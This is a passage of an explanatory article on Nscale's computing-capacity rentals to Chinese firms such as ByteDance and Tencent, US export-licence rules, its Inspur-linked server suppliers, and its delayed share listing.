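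Nscale would take a serious risk by continuing without a licence, because BIS has threatened to restrict later shipments to data centres that do so. ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей*, drawing on the November prospectus, reports that Nscale has about 50,000 active chips out of a planned 461,000. Many of the rest are for sites in the United States, so they will not need to be exported. But the 30,000 Rubin chips for Microsoft have to go to Norway, and Nscale would be foolish to endanger that delivery to keep 2,304 chips rented to ByteDance.

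### Contracts for at least 30 megawatts

On 1 December the Financial Times reported that Nscale had agreed to provide Chinese customers with at least 30 megawatts of computing capacity, worth about $3 billion. The report drew on internal documents and people familiar with the arrangements, according to Hindustan Times. Reuters said in *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA* that it could not immediately verify the report.

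The total includes both chips already running and chips Nscale has yet to install. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) also describes the deals as at different stages.

| Customer | Site | Chips | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200s | In use |
| ByteDance | Iceland | Number not reported | In use |
| Tencent | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s | Agreed, with the site due for completion in early 2027 |
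| Alibaba | Not reported | Not reported | Discussed |

The Indonesian site will start with 24 megawatts. According to Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*, Tencent's chips will take up nearly half of that, or about 12 megawatts. The Glomfjord cluster needs another 4. This leaves about 14 of the 30 megawatts, close to the 15 that Nscale agreed to rent in Iceland. The figures fit if ByteDance uses, or has signed up for, almost the whole Icelandic site. That would also help explain how it could have remained Nscale's largest customer in the first half of 2026. But this is an inference from rounded numbers, and an unnamed Chinese customer could account for part of the gap.

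The $3 billion is harder to explain. Microsoft's cancelled project at Loughton would have put 23,000 GB300s in 50 megawatts. At that density, 30 megawatts would hold about 13,800 chips, and $3 billion would be $217,000 per chip. Over five years of constant use, that is almost $5 an hour, well above Datasection's $3.09. The newest chips cost more to rent, and the contracts may also be longer than five years or cover more than the 30-megawatt minimum.

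Most of this business must be newer than the original Glomfjord cluster, because Nscale's active long-term contracts were worth about $0.5 billion at the end of 2025, according to ServerNews. By the November prospectus they had reached $6.4 billion, or $105.8 billion including contracts for future capacity. The Chinese deals would be less than 3 per cent of the $105.8 billion.

Tencent's contract is more exposed to the new rule than Spring's. If BIS counts a GB300 like a B300, 6,000 of them have a combined TPP of 324 million, 27 times the threshold. The 90-day period does not help, because the data centre is unfinished. Indonesia is also one of the five countries where shipments need a licence regardless of who will use the chips, and Nscale, being British, cannot use the exemption for US companies. So even if an Indonesian bank replaced Tencent, Nscale would still need a licence to bring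 in any chips that had not yet arrived.

Nscale's talks with Alibaba became more complicated in late November, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and one of Alibaba's Singapore units to the Entity List (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The department cited a risk that the listed companies would divert advanced chips. Alibaba denied ever having done so. The listing does not cover the rest of the group, so Nscale could still negotiate with another Alibaba company. However, any large rental would need a licence, and the listing is unlikely to help the application.

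### The cancelled Oracle and Moonshot rentals

Two other Chinese customers have already lost deals. In 2026 Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle at data centres in South-East Asia. The deal was for five years and about $7 billion, with some 30 per cent paid upfront, according to Reuters' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from Oracle to accelerate AI push*, which cites the Financial Times. Oracle later scrapped the deal under pressure from the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times.

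Neither company said which chips the contract covered. The price works out at about $1.60 per chip-hour, which according to Tom's Hardware fits the older Hopper generation better than Blackwell. Even 100,000 Hopper H100s would have had more than 130 times the computing power that the new rule allows without a licence.

Moonshot gave up a smaller deal itself. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, says the company had contracted to rent B300s from a South-East Asian neocloud, starting as early as 2027. Moonshot wanted the chips badly enough to agree to pay about half of the $150 million in advance, when 15 per cent is more usual. The report does not say whether Moonshot had paid the advance, or whether the neocloud would have to return it.

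Both customers seem to have lost capacity they had not begun to use, whereas Spring's chips were already running when the rule arrived. If the rental ended, Spring would have to move live products or unfinished research elsewhere, and Nscale would lose income it already receives. Spring and Nscale therefore have more reason than Moonshot did to wait for a licence decision.

Tencent's contract with Nscale looks much more like Moonshot's. It is for the same generation of chips, in the same country, at a site that will not be ready until next year. The Jakarta Post expects more cancellations, particularly of projects under construction, but the reports of 1 December do not suggest that Tencent has withdrawn from this contract.

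### Inspur and the equipment at Glomfjord

Nscale also faces questions about its suppliers. Faisal writes that the Financial Times identified Aivres and Kaytus as suppliers for the Glomfjord site. Both are subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker. The US government put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 and added six more Inspur companies, including one in Taiwan, in March 2025. Neither Aivres nor Kaytus is on the list. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that BIS accused Inspur of illegally obtaining American hardware for servers, some for customers linked to the Chinese armed forces.

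The Entity List generally restricts sales to a listed organisation, not purchases from it, so buying from these companies was not in itself a breach. Before the affiliates rule of 2025, the restrictions also did not automatically apply to a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries.

The legal position depends partly on who handled the chips. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips* describes Aivres as a Silicon Valley company that took over from Inspur's American office after the 2023 listing. Nvidia can deliver chips to a company inside the United States without exporting them. Aivres could then have shipped finished servers to Nscale in Norway, which was not a restricted destination. But the 2023 ownership test would have applied to an Inspur subsidiary outside the United States that took delivery of B200s, because its ultimate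 parent is Chinese. The press accounts do not report what either company supplied to Glomfjord or which of them had the chips.

US law also forbids anyone to buy restricted products on behalf of a listed company. The New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of it was computers containing Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. Data centres serving ByteDance and Alibaba were among the recipients. Four officials said the federal government had begun looking into Aivres's business, but it was unclear how far the inquiry had got. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to the newspaper.

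The shipments the newspaper traced went to another part of the world, so none of this shows that the servers at Glomfjord were illegal. But if investigators found a violation involving the Glomfjord servers, Nscale and Macquarie could also face legal trouble under General Prohibition 10.

Faisal reports that Nscale disclosed in a November filing that it was reviewing its ties to a company on a US trade blacklist, which it did not name. Inspur is an obvious candidate given the reported suppliers. Megaspeed and the Alibaba unit are not obvious candidates, because the Commerce Department listed them only after the filing. The company could also have no connection to Glomfjord.

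### The rule on majority-owned affiliates

In September 2025, BIS tried to extend the restrictions on listed organisations to their unlisted subsidiaries through its Affiliates Rule, also called the 50% Rule. The rule automatically covers any foreign company that is at least half owned by a listed organisation. Ownership can be indirect, and BIS adds together the stakes of several listed owners. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 per cent, which together reach the threshold. Control alone does not trigger the rule, so a firm is not covered if a listed company appoints most of its directors but holds only 40 per cent of its shares.

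BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 without changing the rule's text. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the new date matches the extension of the truce. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will take effect again about five weeks before Nscale's licence deadline.

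The rule's return would affect the two suppliers differently. It covers only foreign companies, so Aivres, a US company, would stay outside it even if Inspur owned all of Aivres. Kaytus would fall under the rule if it is a foreign company and listed members of the Inspur group own at least half of it. Anyone sending Kaytus controlled American goods would then need a licence, which could make it harder for Kaytus to supply Nscale with new servers or spare parts. The purchases Nscale made while the rule was suspended would not become illegal.

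The rule would change less for Nscale's customers than its name suggests, because restrictions on a company extend to its subsidiaries but not to its owner. The listing of Alibaba's Singapore unit would extend to companies at least half owned by that unit, but not to its parent or other parts of the group.

### The delayed share listing

Nscale amended its prospectus on 12 November but still did not state how many shares it would sell or at what price. CNA reported that Nscale had a preliminary net loss of $1.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, more than five times its revenue. Two days before the amendment, the Telegraph had reported that executives were considering delaying the share sale until 2027.

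Investors had been resisting Nscale's asking price since before the rule. Its backers valued it at $14.6 billion in March, according to CNA, and by the autumn it wanted $30 billion or more. The Business Times reported in October that some investors thought $16 billion to $19 billion more realistic. Their reasons included the failure of a listing planned by Firmus, an Australian data-centre company. Shares in Nscale's competitors had also fallen sharply. Nscale was still answering the SEC's comments on its filing at the time, and planned to start marketing the shares after resolving those comments.

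Funding is also a more urgent problem for Nscale than ByteDance is. Nscale needs "additional financing" to meet its 2027 commitments, Sen reports in *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Warns It Needs More 'Financing' Amid $44.6B Anthropic Contract*. It has ordered many Nvidia chips for Anthropic but has no binding commitments for the funding that contract requires. ServerNews adds that Anthropic may be able to cancel without penalty if Nscale delivers late. A failed or smaller listing would make late delivery more likely, and the $46 million a year that Spring might pay at Glomfjord could do very little to prevent it.

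The rule can still hurt the listing, because it gives investors another reason to doubt Nscale, which already needs their money. The November prospectus left out the relationship with ByteDance. It also could not describe the licence Nscale now needs, because Nscale filed it four days before BIS released the rule. Nscale would normally have to add such information before selling shares, if it is material. If the company waits until after 17 February, it may be able to tell investors whether ByteDance is still a customer.
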